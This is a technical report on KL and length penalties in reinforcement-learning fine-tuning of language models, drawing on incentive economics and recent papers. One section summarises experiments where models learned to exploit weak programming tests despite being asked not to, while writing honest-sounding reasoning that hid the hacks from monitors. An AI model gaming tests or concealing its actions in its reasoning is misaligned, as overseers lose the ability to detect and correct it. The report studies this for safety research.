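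Collecting new comparisons during training improves the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered a run divided into *k* rounds, with a new reward model trained for each round on the current policy's responses. If the constants *A* and *B* stay the same in every round and the distances *d* add up, their formula implies that the gold score peaks *k* times as high, at *k* times the distance. They did not test this, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. But it suggests that a designer who can keep collecting human judgements should use stronger incentives, and keep weak incentives for proxies that can't be updated.

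## Behaviour that no reward measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers with several tasks do a certain amount without a bonus, as the builder on a fixed wage does, because they enjoy the work up to a point. The salesperson on commission, by contrast, did nothing when the commission fell to zero.

Economists' models with a single task usually leave out the work a person would do unpaid, because it makes no difference to the best contract. With several tasks it can matter a great deal, because pay for one task can draw effort away from another that the worker was doing for nothing. The builder, for example, took less care once the homeowner offered a bonus for speed. Similarly, factory workers on piece rates may neglect or abuse the machines they share.

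Before fine-tuning, the reference model already writes grammatical sentences, names the capital of Peru correctly and sets out its reasoning in readable steps. A reward that checks only the final answer does not reward any of these behaviours. They resemble work that an employer does not pay for, which the employer protects by keeping the incentives for paid work weak. A designer can also use a KL penalty, which penalises changes to anything the reference model does, whether or not a reward depends on it.

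### What the penalty keeps in theory

For behaviour that has no effect on the reward, the formula for the optimal policy gives a precise prediction. The derivation below is original, and it makes the same assumptions as the formula: β is positive, the policy can be any probability distribution, and training reaches the optimum. Split each response into a part *a* that determines the reward, such as the final answer, and a part *s* that contains everything else, such as the language, layout and reasoning. The optimal policy is then

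$$\pi^*(a,s)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}\;\pi_0(s\mid a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi^*(s\mid a)=\pi_0(s\mid a)$$

The reward changes how often each answer appears, but responses with the same answer keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. This is true for any positive KL coefficient β, however small, because changing those probabilities would increase the penalty without increasing the reward.

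Unrewarded behaviour can still become rarer overall. Suppose the reference model answers correctly half the time, and gives readable reasoning with 60% of its correct answers and 96% of its wrong ones. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing.

| | Correct answers | Readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 78% |
| Optimal policy, β = 1 | 73% | 70% |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.5 | 88% | 64% |
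| Optimal policy, β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | 60% |

With a penalty, readability falls because correct answers were less readable to begin with, but it never falls below 60%, however strong the incentive. Without a penalty, nothing stops it from falling further, because a policy that is always right gets the maximum reward whether all or none of its reasoning is readable.

The floor holds only if readability has no effect on the reward. Suppose the scorer gives correct answers with garbled reasoning an extra 0.001 points, perhaps because garbled reasoning is slightly more accurate. The next table shows the share of correct answers whose reasoning stays readable at three KL weights developers have used.

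| KL weight β | Correct answers with readable reasoning |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 59% |
| 0.001 | 36% |
| 0.0001 | 0.007% |

At the smallest weight, the policy behaves like the builder, and a tiny bonus for something else wipes out the unpaid work. (GRPO can make this worse. When every answer in a group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation inflates a difference of 0.001 to the size of the usual difference between right and wrong.)

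Real training also departs from the assumptions in two ways. First, a network uses the same weights for many behaviours, so changing one behaviour to earn reward can change others. The KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model in proportion to its weight β, and when β is small, this may be too slow to undo the unwanted changes. Second, the penalty covers only the training prompts, so the formula doesn't predict how a model trained on mathematics will answer questions about French history.

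### Does the penalty prevent forgetting?

Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *APO* on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. They trained it with GRPO on reasoning problems, once with a KL penalty and once without. The unpenalized model learned faster and, at most points in training, scored higher on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images. But it did worse than the penalized model on general benchmarks, a pattern the multitask theory would predict.

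Later in training, the unpenalized model's MathVista score also began to fall, while the penalized model's kept rising slowly. Hong and colleagues attribute both losses to forgetting. If they are right, the rewarded task also depended on the forgotten knowledge. A designer who tracked only performance on that task would then still have a reason to use the penalty, but would discover it late.

Their remedy was to vary the KL weight. When the policy answers a question correctly, they multiply β by

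$$f(d)=1-e^{\,e(d-1)}$$

where *d* is the share of the policy's sampled answers to that question that were wrong. If half were wrong, a correct answer incurs 74% of the usual penalty, and if nine in ten were wrong, it incurs 24%. The policy can therefore move furthest from the reference model on questions where the reference model has least to offer. The resulting model improved from 57.8 to 66.2 on MathVista, and its general scores also rose, from 54.1 to 61.3 on one benchmark and from 47.6 to 48.9 on another. Hong and colleagues also strengthened the negative signal for long wrong answers in that run, so the varying KL weight may not explain all of the improvement.

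A KL penalty does not guarantee that a model keeps the skills it isn't being trained on. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, trained four small models on mathematics, always with a KL weight of 0.001, and then tested them on logic questions. Phi-3.5-mini answered 66.0% of the questions in one logic test correctly before training and 67.6% after GRPO with a reward for correctness alone. When the reward also favoured short answers, the model's score fell to 51.0% or 49.8%, depending on the reward formula. Perhaps the penalty was too small to outweigh a direct incentive to write less, although the other three models lost little or nothing from their starting scores.

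The small effect of the correctness reward may be partly explained by GRPO being on-policy, meaning that the policy learns from responses it has just written itself. Supervised fine-tuning instead teaches a model to imitate text from elsewhere. In Dymetman's toy case, a policy could become always right at a divergence of only 0.69 nats from the reference model, by keeping that model's mix of correct answers. Training the model to copy a textbook solution that it would have written once in a billion attempts would take a divergence of 20.7 nats, even though the final answer might be the same.

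This comparison is original and shows only that on-policy training can reach a given accuracy with much less change on the training prompts. It doesn't prove that less change there means less forgetting elsewhere, and an actual run can drift further than the minimum. Still, it suggests why removing the KL penalty sometimes does little harm, since training a model on its own answers already preserves much of what the penalty is meant to protect.

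### Stability and retention

Some of the best-known arguments for the KL penalty concern a different problem, the collapse of the policy's entropy. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe NVIDIA's training of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model over eight successive runs, taking about 16,000 GPU hours. They kept a KL weight of just 0.0001. Without it, entropy dropped sharply early in training, and the policy's sampled answers became too similar for GRPO to learn much from comparing them. The penalty slowed this collapse, but so did a looser clipping rule and an adaptive entropy bonus. The comparison measured entropy but not whether the policy retained other skills.

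The penalized runs also had problems. When the NVIDIA team extended the first run, the model's score on competitive programming fell sharply. In the third run, the responses suddenly grew longer, mainly because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. Stopping after the answer is a good example of behaviour that the reward hadn't measured. The starting model normally did it, but a small KL penalty failed to preserve it, so the team began penalizing responses that didn't end properly.

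The team dealt with the first problem by replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimizer. Replacing the reference also helped Ackermann and colleagues reduce reward hacking, but it protects only the skills the policy still has. If the policy has already lost some knowledge of French history, the new reference model lacks it too, and the KL penalty would discourage relearning it. A designer could keep an older copy to test for gradual losses that a comparison with the latest reference would miss.

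Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Ring-Zero*. They used reinforcement learning to train a trillion-parameter model to reason, starting from a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions or write out its reasoning. In a test on a smaller model with 104 billion parameters, training remained stable with the KL penalty, but when they removed it, entropy collapsed and then reward did too.

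This crash had more to do with a mismatch between two programs than with forgotten grammar or general knowledge. Large training runs often use one program to generate responses and another to update the weights, and rounding differences make them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Tang and colleagues used an algorithm that strongly amplifies rare tokens, which makes such differences more dangerous. Without the penalty, the gap between the two programs kept growing. The team also changed how the algorithm compares the two probabilities, and training without that correction collapsed within about 800 steps. Here the penalty stabilized training, and other engineering fixes can partly do the same.

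After the first round of reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on short, correct solutions from the trained model. They then dropped the KL penalty because they thought the new model was a strong starting point and the penalty would only restrict exploration. Accuracy on a 2026 mathematics competition rose from 88.1% to 92.5% in the next round. A language model also judged the reasoning from the project's model clearer and more coherent than that of four other models. So reasoning can stay readable through long training without a KL penalty, although selecting short solutions probably helped.

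The two projects give opposite advice about when the penalty is useful. *Scaling Up RL* argues that removing it makes sense for base models, which must change a lot to learn to reason, while a model that already reasons coherently benefits from keeping it. Tang and colleagues needed it for a base model and dropped it once the model reasoned well. The two projects used very different model sizes and algorithms, so both could be right about their own runs. Their disagreement suggests that a designer can't decide whether to use the penalty from the starting model alone.

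Developers are also divided on whether to use a KL penalty. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO from 2025, omits it, and *Scaling Up RL* names three more 2025 projects whose developers argued for removing it: VAPO, DeepCoder and Skywork Open Reasoner. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that popularized GRPO, used a penalty weight of 0.001. Some developers of image-and-text models change the penalty during training. Hong and colleagues cite MM-Eureka, which added it only in a second stage, and OThink-MR1, which gradually increased it.

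### Too loose or too tight

If a small KL weight fails to preserve useful behaviour, the obvious response is to increase it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried a wide range of weights in *ARMOR*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO until its score on AIME 2024, a high-school competition, was about to decline. They then continued training from that best version, which they also used as the reference model.

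Without a KL penalty, the competition score fell immediately, although the model kept getting better at the training problems. KL weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. A weight of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving. The model had learned patterns that worked on the training problems but not on new ones. This wasn't the usual kind of reward hacking, because the reward was an accurate check of each answer.

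Huang and colleagues blame the direction of the KL divergence. The reverse KL penalises the policy for producing responses that the reference model rarely gives, but barely penalises it for abandoning responses that the reference model often gives. Suppose the reference model uses a certain method in 10% of its solutions. If the policy drops the method completely, the reverse KL is only 0.11 nats, which gives a penalty of about 0.01 points at β = 0.1. If the policy still used the method once in a million solutions, the forward KL would be 1.06 nats, ten times as much. In their experiment, raising β greatly reduced the reverse KL but reduced the forward KL much less.

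This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Their main runs put the K3 estimator in the loss, where its average gradient at each token is that of a forward KL, as Shah and colleagues showed. That should discourage the policy from dropping methods. But a token that the policy has almost stopped using appears in almost no samples, so in a typical batch the penalty does nothing to restore it. Huang and colleagues report the same pattern with another estimator, whose gradient at each token is that of the reverse KL, so choosing one estimator over the other doesn't seem to solve the problem.

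Their solution draws a correct response from the reference model for every training question and adds it to the group of new responses that the algorithm scores. The policy is then rewarded for keeping the old solution available, instead of being penalized for losing it. Together with a change to the update rule that allows more exploration, this kept the competition score rising for longer. The approach only works if someone can recognize a good old answer, so it can preserve ways of solving checkable problems but not a pleasant tone that no scorer measures.

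In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, this is closer to measuring the second task than to weakening the incentive on the first, so economists would expect it to permit stronger incentives overall. The same reasoning applies to including general questions in the training set, if the designer can score the answers.

### Readable reasoning that hides the behaviour

Readable reasoning is valuable partly because developers monitor it for signs of misconduct. That only works if the reasoning matches what the model then does. A KL penalty measures how far the text has moved from the reference model's text, not whether the reasoning matches the model's actions.

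Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, found in *Preliminary investigation* that the penalty can make the match worse. They trained open-weight models on programming problems so difficult that the models solved fewer than 2% of them. The prompt described known weaknesses in the tests and included a request not to exploit them. Training rewarded passing the tests and using the required format for reasoning, regardless of what the reasoning contained, and the models learned to cheat despite the request.

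A language model judged another model's reasoning unfaithful if it didn't match the output, for instance if the model being judged wrote about solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. Across three random seeds, Olmo-3-32b's reasoning was consistently less faithful with a KL weight of 0.02 than with none. For Qwen-2.5-32b, with one seed, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. The KL term contributed only about 2–3% of the total loss, so a designer could easily have dismissed it as negligible.

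Applying the penalty only to the final output, not the reasoning, roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Deducting 0.5 points for unfaithful reasoning, compared with 4 points for a successful hack, made the reasoning almost entirely faithful. Golechha and colleagues are unsure whether that deduction is safe, because a policy might learn to satisfy the judge without becoming easier to monitor.

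Their preferred explanation is that the KL penalty suppresses honest descriptions of the hack. The reference model usually reasons about solving the problem, so text about cheating is penalised. If the policy needs that text to find the hack, the reward for passing the tests can outweigh the penalty. Once the policy can produce the hack without writing about it, the reward no longer depends on the reasoning, and the penalty pulls the reasoning back towards the reference model's. The reasoning stayed closer to the reference model's when it was unfaithful, which is consistent with this explanation. In separate tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always find known exploits without writing any reasoning first.

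This seems to contradict the earlier formula, which implies that the penalty preserves the reference model's link between its reasoning and its answers. A small example, with numbers and an argument original to this report, suggests a way to reconcile them. Suppose the reference model writes about cheating in one of every 1,000 responses and then cheats half the time. After honest-sounding reasoning, it cheats only once in 100,000 responses. About 98% of its cheating therefore follows reasoning that mentions it. A policy that always cheats, while keeping the reverse KL of the whole response as low as possible, would also mention cheating in about 98% of its responses.

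GRPO's usual penalty works differently. It penalises each token only for that token's own departure from the reference model, so a sentence about cheating gets no credit for making the later hack more likely under the reference model. If the policy has learned to cheat after any reasoning, the best way to reduce the penalty on the reasoning is to write it exactly as the reference model would. The policy would then mention the hack once in 1,000 responses and cheat every time. Golechha and colleagues put their penalty in the loss, as GRPO does. Repeating their experiment with K1 in the reward, which penalises the response as a whole, would test whether the placement matters. Even the exact penalty would not help if the reference model usually cheated without mentioning it.

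Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as Cheng (2026) quotes it in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a similar effect in a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%, so the model appeared to hack more while writing about it less.

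The UK institute's models that hacked openly, with faithful reasoning, had a misalignment rate about three times as high in evaluations outside the training task as models that hacked with unfaithful reasoning. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons about a hack may learn something more general about cheating than a model that has memorized it. If so, removing the KL penalty would make the cheating easier to detect but might also make it spread further beyond the training task, and fixing the training tests would be better than either keeping or removing the penalty.

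It is hard to judge how often this happens in commercial training. The experiments used only three exploits, each of which worked on every problem, so the models could memorize them easily. The companies behind the leading closed models also don't generally disclose whether they use a KL penalty. Golechha and colleagues argue that a company claiming not to optimize its models' written reasoning should report any KL penalty, because a penalty on every token trains the reasoning too.

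## The length penalty as a price on tokens

Generating tokens takes time and money, whereas incurring a KL penalty makes nobody poorer. A model does a full round of computation for every token it writes, and later tokens take more computation because the model has more text to attend to. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) timed a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at 93 seconds per response on a set of competition problems. After they trained it to write less, the time fell to 24 seconds.

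The token price λ can pass a real cost on to the policy, much as a company might charge each department for the computing it uses. The department then has a reason to run only the jobs that are worth the price.

A length penalty also resembles effort cost more closely than a KL penalty does, because a policy avoids it by writing nothing. If every response earned the same reward before the penalty, the best policy would stop writing immediately, just as a salesperson who earned no commission would have no financial incentive to sell.

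Developers use length penalties to save computation or to correct a reward model that favours long answers. To save computation, the designer should set the price per token at what a token costs to generate. When the penalty is meant to correct the reward model, the right price is the size of the bias per token, even if computing is free.

### How long a policy should think

The following example is original and assumes a simple success curve. A policy spends *L* tokens on a problem and then answers correctly with probability 1 − e^(−*L*/τ), where τ measures the problem's difficulty. Spending τ tokens gives a 63% chance of success, and spending 3τ gives 95%. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and λ is 0.0001. The policy maximizes

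$$1-e^{-L/\tau}-\lambda L$$

One more token raises the chance of success by e^(−*L*/τ)/τ. The policy should keep going until that gain falls to λ, which gives

$$L^*=\tau\ln\frac{1}{\lambda\tau}\qquad\text{when }\lambda\tau<1$$

At this length, the chance of failure is exactly λτ.

| Difficulty τ | Best length in tokens | Chance of success | Reward minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,498 | 95% | 0.80 |
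| 2,000 | 3,219 | 80% | 0.48 |
| 4,000 | 3,665 | 60% | 0.23 |
| 8,000 | 1,785 | 20% | 0.02 |
| 10,000 or more | 0 | 0% | 0 |

As problems get harder, the policy's responses first lengthen, up to a maximum of 3,679 tokens, and then shorten. Once τ reaches 10,000, even the first token adds no more to the expected reward than the penalty subtracts, so the policy answers without reasoning.

Giving up is efficient if λ is the true cost of a token and 1 is the true value of a correct answer. For instance, if a correct answer is worth 10 cents, a λ of 0.0001 corresponds to $10 per million tokens. At that price, spending 20,000 tokens on a problem costs 20 cents, twice what the correct answer is worth.

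If the length penalty or the reward for a correct answer is set wrongly, the same behaviour is a distortion. If the penalty is twice the true cost of a token, the best length for a problem with τ = 4,000 is 6,438 tokens, which gives an 80% chance of success. The policy stops at 3,665 and loses about 0.06 points of value per problem. Undervaluing important problems can be much worse. If the penalty is correct but a correct answer to a problem with τ = 10,000 is worth 5 points, the policy should use 16,094 tokens, for a net gain of 2.39 points, but a policy rewarded with only 1 point won't attempt the problem.

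The designer can set a single price per token without knowing how hard each problem is. However, this hidden difficulty is also the kind of private information that can let a worker earn rent.

### Charging for wrong answers

In the example, the length penalty applies to every token the policy generates, whether or not it succeeds. This accurately reflects computing use, because a failed attempt uses as much computing as a successful one of the same length. But during training, it also rewards giving up early, because a short failed attempt is penalized less than a long one.

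Suppose the policy fails three times on the same problem, with responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. Without a length penalty, all three score zero and provide no learning signal for GRPO. With a penalty of λ = 0.0001 per token, the scores are −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, which GRPO normalizes to +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the update strongly favours the shortest failure. A problem that is too hard now may become worth solving later in training, but the policy may never improve enough to solve it if it has already learned to give short answers without attempting a solution.

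One solution is to charge only for correct answers. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, did this by discounting the reward for correctness:

$$\text{reward}=\gamma^{K}\times\text{correctness}+\text{formatting reward}$$

Here *K* is the number of reasoning tokens and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. A wrong answer gets no correctness reward at any length, so the policy can't gain by failing sooner. When *K* is not too large, γ^*K* is close to 1 − (1 − γ)*K*, so a discount factor of 0.9999 acts like a price of 0.0001 per token on correct answers.

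Ayoub and colleagues left the formatting and the final answer out of *K*. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes dropped required tags or the final zeros of long numbers.

Another solution is to lower the price on problems the policy rarely solves. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report on a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters, describes a length penalty of

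$$0.25\times\text{pass rate}\times\frac{\text{length}}{\text{maximum length}}$$

The pass rate is the share of the policy's sampled answers to the problem that are correct. The penalty applies to both correct and incorrect answers, but it is zero if every answer is incorrect, as in the three-failure example. Microsoft AI wanted the policy to explore long solutions to hard problems and to cut redundant loops and hedging on easy ones.

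Discounting and pass-rate scaling lead to the same response length in the example above. This result is also original. With either method, the policy stops when the next token's contribution to its chance of success falls to λ times that chance. For pass-rate scaling, this assumes that the policy treats the current pass rate as fixed. The best length is τ·ln(1 + 1/(λτ)), which never reaches zero.

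| Difficulty τ | Same price for every answer | Discounting or pass-rate scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,498 tokens, 95% correct | 1,522 tokens, 95% correct |
| 4,000 | 3,665 tokens, 60% correct | 5,011 tokens, 71% correct |
| 10,000 | 0 tokens, 0% correct | 6,931 tokens, 50% correct |
| 40,000 | 0 tokens, 0% correct | 8,926 tokens, 20% correct |

If λ is the true cost of a token, the tokens in the last two rows of the right-hand column cost more than the reward the policy can expect. The policy uses 0.69 points' worth of tokens for a 50% chance of earning 1 point, and then 0.89 points' worth for a 20% chance. Both methods therefore subsidize attempts at hard problems. The subsidy makes sense during training, when the policy can also learn from its attempts, but the trained model will keep making these attempts after deployment, when it no longer learns from them.

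Microsoft AI's price is also too low to pass on much of the cost of computing. Its team trained only on problems with pass rates between 10% and 80%, so a response of the maximum length loses between 0.025 and 0.2 points. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a long correct answer always outscores a short wrong one. During training, the team raised the maximum length from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens but kept the weight at 0.25, which cut the price per token by a factor of eight. They removed the penalty when the maximum reached 128,000.

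Although the length penalty rises with the pass rate, the policy has almost no incentive to give fewer correct answers to keep the penalty low. With 128 samples per problem, one more correct answer raises the pass rate by less than 1 percentage point. Economists call this kind of incentive the ratchet effect. For example, employees may hold back this year if they expect good results to raise next year's target.

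### Charging long answers relative to short ones

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an October report on a series of models trained mainly for coding and other work with tools, describes a penalty that compares successful answers with one another. If the pass rate on a problem is above a set minimum, each successful answer loses

$$X\left[\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\ell/\ell^{*}-1-\delta}{s-\delta},\,0,\,1\right)\right]^{k}$$

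where ℓ is the answer's length and ℓ\* is a chosen percentile of the lengths of the successful answers. The penalty starts when an answer is longer than ℓ\* by a fraction δ and reaches its maximum, *X*, when the excess is *s*. The exponent *k* controls how steeply the penalty rises, and "clip" keeps the fraction between 0 and 1.

With invented values of *X* = 0.2, δ = 0, *s* = 1 and *k* = 1, and a reference length of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens loses 0.1 points, and one of 2,000 tokens or more loses 0.2. The penalty doesn't apply to wrong answers.

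Penalizing an answer for its length relative to other successful answers to the same problem resembles paying salespeople according to how they compare with colleagues in the same market. If a problem needs long reasoning, all the successful answers will be long, and none of them will lose much. But the penalty no longer tracks the cost of tokens. The penalties would stay the same if every successful answer doubled in length, and if every answer became very short, the longest would still lose points for a difference worth almost nothing.

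Xiaomi found that the length penalty improved generalization and slowed the growth in token use, but did not stop it. The models generally used more tokens as their scores rose on coding, workflow and visual design tasks, which is reasonable if the extra tokens helped solve more problems.

Other developers adjust the price during training. Li et al. (2026) raise the penalty when responses exceed a target length and relax it when they are shorter. The designer sets the target and the penalty adjusts to it, much as a regulator caps emissions and lets trading set the price of permits. The method shortened two models' reasoning by 60% on average while keeping their performance competitive. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) allows the price to turn negative. For each question, it sorts the sampled answers by length and compares the accuracy of the longer and shorter halves. It rewards length if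 the longer half is more accurate, penalizes length if the shorter half is, and otherwise does neither.

All of these methods treat the tokens within a response alike. *APR* (2026) argues that they may therefore remove necessary steps along with redundant ones. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) uses a more targeted penalty, which applies to the tokens a model writes after it first reaches the correct answer. This shortened responses by 28% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 40% for a 32-billion-parameter one, but accuracy fell by 1.6 and 2.5 points, perhaps because some of the checking after a first correct answer is useful.

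### What shortening costs in accuracy

Ayoub and colleagues argue that reasoning can be shortened, up to a point, without reducing accuracy. They prove that with finitely many policies, a discount factor close enough to 1 selects the shortest of the most accurate ones. Such a discount factor acts as a very small price on tokens, which can break ties between equally accurate policies but can't outweigh any difference in accuracy.

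The theorem guarantees a saving in tokens only if some tokens are useless. In the example with the success curve, every extra token helps a little, so the most accurate policy is the longest one allowed. A discount mild enough to preserve that policy's accuracy would save no tokens.

In practice, many tokens turned out to be unnecessary. Ayoub and colleagues trained several models with and without discounting, and the table gives some of their results.

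| Model and test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 → 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 → 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 → 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 → 716 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 → 708 |

Ayoub and colleagues picked the shortest discounted setting that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, so the table shows the effect of a well-chosen price. In a separate test on a smaller model, heavier discounting reduced accuracy. A policy that changes too fast under discounting can also collapse, learning to stop early and losing its ability to reason. To prevent this, they added a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. The discount sets the price of a token, and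 the KL penalty slows the policy's response to that price.

Liu and colleagues attributed the accuracy loss in earlier methods to poor optimization rather than the form of the penalty. To test this, they used the simplest penalty, truncation, which gives zero reward to any response that exceeds a fixed limit. They set the limit at 4,000 tokens, well below the average length of the model's responses before training.

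A limit like this can sharply reduce the accuracy of a model that hasn't trained with it. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a hard limit on GSM8K with a method that gradually steers an existing model towards shorter answers as it writes. At about 200 tokens per answer, the steered model was about 63% accurate, compared with 6% under the hard limit.

Training can teach the model to finish in time, but Liu and colleagues found that truncation makes the training signal worse in three ways:

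- Cutting off responses makes the scores noisier, and GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation turns the noise into bias. They normalized across the whole batch of problems instead, which raised accuracy by about 3% at a similar length.
- The usual clipping rule blocked updates to rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. They relaxed the upper limit on those updates.
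- At the start, nearly half of the problems produced 16 answers that all scored zero. Later, about 40% produced 16 answers that were all correct. They discarded both kinds of group and sampled more problems.

The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests, along with average length across five.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 84.3% → 87.0% | 29.8% → 34.4% | 10,499 → 2,466 |
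| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 93.6% → 94.2% | 55.4% → 55.6% | 7,747 → 2,405 |
| Nemotron 8B | 95.4% → 95.0% | 66.4% → 63.5% | 5,996 → 2,735 |

Liu and colleagues then kept their training recipe and replaced truncation with three more elaborate penalties. These changed the balance between length and accuracy, but none gave a clearly better combination of the two. One earlier penalty did better with the new recipe than it had originally. This is good evidence that optimization was a large part of the problem, at least for right-or-wrong rewards.

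The table doesn't show that responses can be shortened without losing accuracy, because it compares each model with itself before this training, so any improvement includes the benefit of extra training on mathematics problems. An equally trained model without a length limit might have done better. Nemotron, the strongest of the three at the start, lost almost 3 points on AIME even with the improved recipe and a looser limit of 6,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to public training data that was too easy for the model. They recovered the loss by taking only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaling them down by 30%, and adding them to the original model. This brought the average length back up to 3,237 tokens.

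Shorter responses also let a designer generate more attempts in the same time. The 7-billion-parameter model with shortened responses produced 256 answers to each AIME problem in 85 seconds, less time than the original model needed for one, and at least one of the 256 was correct for 83% of the problems. The extra attempts help only if someone can recognize the correct answer.

### When longer reasoning is less accurate

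In the success curve above, accuracy never falls as reasoning gets longer, but in real models it can. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models with various length penalties and otherwise matched settings. In many cases, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. In the clearest example, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with a penalty that brought responses to about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% without a penalty, when responses ran to over 12,000 tokens.

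Nohara and colleagues also checked the answer that each model gave most often across many samples. This answer was correct more often as responses got longer, so the model had not simply become worse at mathematics, but individual answers scattered more widely around it. A user who reads one response may therefore be better off with a model that reasons for a moderate length. A user who samples many responses and takes the most common answer could benefit from longer reasoning, if the extra accuracy justifies the extra tokens.

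Wu et al. (2026), in *When More Is Less*, attribute the decline in accuracy to errors building up over successive steps. Suppose that, in the earlier example, each token also carries an independent one-in-10,000 risk of a mistake that ruins the answer. The chance of avoiding such a mistake over *L* tokens is 0.9999^*L*, the same factor that discounting applied earlier. For a problem with τ = 4,000, accuracy itself now peaks at about 5,011 tokens, even without a length penalty.

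Training for accuracy alone should find the length at which accuracy peaks, without any length penalty. If a penalized policy is more accurate, the unpenalized run must have missed the best length, either because it had not finished learning or because what worked on the training problems did not suit the test. The length penalty then helps by correcting a failure of training, which is a separate benefit from saving compute.

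Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, compared shorter and longer responses that the same model gave to the same question. They argue that reasoning helps because of its content, not because extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. If so, a penalty that removes only padding should not reduce accuracy, but it is difficult to penalize length without also removing useful reasoning.

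### Correcting a reward that favours long answers

A reward model can learn that people tend to prefer longer answers and then reward length too much. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, trace length bias and other biases to the gap between the proxy reward and true reasoning quality.

In the simplest case, the proxy reward equals the true value plus *b* points for every token. If each token really costs *c*, the designer should set the penalty λ to *b* + *c*. For example, if *b* is 0.0002 and *c* is 0.0001, λ should be 0.0003. With a right-or-wrong reward, *b* is normally zero, so any λ above *c* discourages reasoning that is worth its cost.

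Only *c* resembles an effort cost. The *b* part corrects the performance measure, which lets the designer use stronger incentives, as blocking a hack does.

Training without a length penalty can produce very long answers. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), removing the penalty made the visible answers grow rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length, a sign that the model was padding its answers for reward. With the penalty, both parts grew at a moderate pace. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), however, an audio reasoning model's responses shrank almost to nothing when training rewarded only the final answer. When training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, responses kept growing until a length penalty restrained them.

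A constant correction works badly on open-ended tasks, because some long answers are long for good reasons. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, that open-ended answers often receive similar scores, so even a small length penalty can change which ones training encourages. The following invented example uses a penalty of 0.00004 per token.

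| Length in tokens | Quality score | Above or below average | Score after the penalty | Above or below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.70 | +0.04 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | +0.02 | 0.64 | +0.04 |
| 500 | 0.60 | −0.06 | 0.58 | −0.02 |

The penalty makes training discourage the best answer. If the first two answers had scored 1 and the third 0, as they might in mathematics, the same penalty would have left both correct answers above average. Weng and colleagues applied an existing length penalty to stored groups of responses to measure how often such reversals occur. The penalty reversed the direction of training for 11.73% of responses with graded rewards, compared with 0.30% when they converted the same rewards to pass or fail.

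The alternative, QGLAS, first decides from quality alone which answers to encourage. It then gives the shorter ones an extra boost, which is larger when the good answers are close in quality. Length can therefore never make QGLAS discourage an answer it would have encouraged for quality. The next table compares QGLAS with two methods that adjust the reward itself. Scores are averages over tests of instruction following, difficult requests and creative writing.

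| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Quality reward only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |

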